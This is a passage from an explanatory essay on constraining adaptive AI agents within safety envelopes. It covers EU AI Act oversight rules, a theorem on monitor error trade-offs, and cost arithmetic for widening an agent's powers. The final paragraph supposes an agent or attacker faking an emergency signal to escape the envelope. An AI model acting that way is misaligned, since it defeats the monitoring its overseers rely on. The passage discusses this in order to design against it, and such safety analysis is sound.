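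Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For instance, a hiring tool that learns only from the performance of people it recommended gets no evidence about good candidates it rejected. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, override its output and stop it safely. Ghanem notes that they must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system. The article does not generally require approval of each action, so an envelope with a working stop control could satisfy it.

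None of these high-risk rules applies yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Dangers nobody foresaw

Critics can object that adaptation is most useful in situations nobody foresaw, which none of these limits cover. For example, a plan for retraining on new scanners would not help a hospital facing an unknown disease.

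An envelope can help with unfamiliar threats because it lists actions rather than causes. Disconnecting a server stops a new worm as well as a known one, just as Auto GCAS makes the same recovery whatever put the jet into its dive. The agent can still adapt how it recognises danger and which permitted actions it combines.

Wan and colleagues' second theorem explains why some situations call for a cautious action rather than a cleverer agent. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let α be the monitor's risk of permitting something unsafe in the dangerous situation, β the chance that it refuses the action in the safe one, and δ how well its observations distinguish the two, from 0 to 1. Then

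$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If the two situations look identical, δ is zero, and a monitor that allows a 1% risk in the dangerous situation must refuse the action at least 99% of the time in the safe one. Learning cannot supply information the sensors do not collect. The system can still choose an action that is safe in both situations or hand control to its backup. The Cruise taxi, for example, could have stayed where it was.

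The objection does hold when every permitted action fails, as when a cap on an adaptive controller's gain rules out the setting that a damaged aircraft needs. Whether to allow more freedom depends on how often that happens. Suppose such an emergency arises once in 100,000 operations and causes a loss of 1,000,000. If more freedom would prevent half of these losses, it would save 5 per operation on average. But if it also led to a mistake causing a loss of 100,000 once in 10,000 operations, it would add an average loss of 10 per operation, so the tighter limits would be better.

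People can improve on both options by granting the wider powers only when the backup is about to fail. If that happens in 1 of 1,000 operations, and mistakes are then a hundred times as likely as before, mistakes cause an average loss of 1 per operation, while the wider powers prevent a loss of up to 5. The signal that the backup is failing must come from a measurement the agent cannot alter. Otherwise, an agent or an attacker could fake an emergency to escape the envelope.
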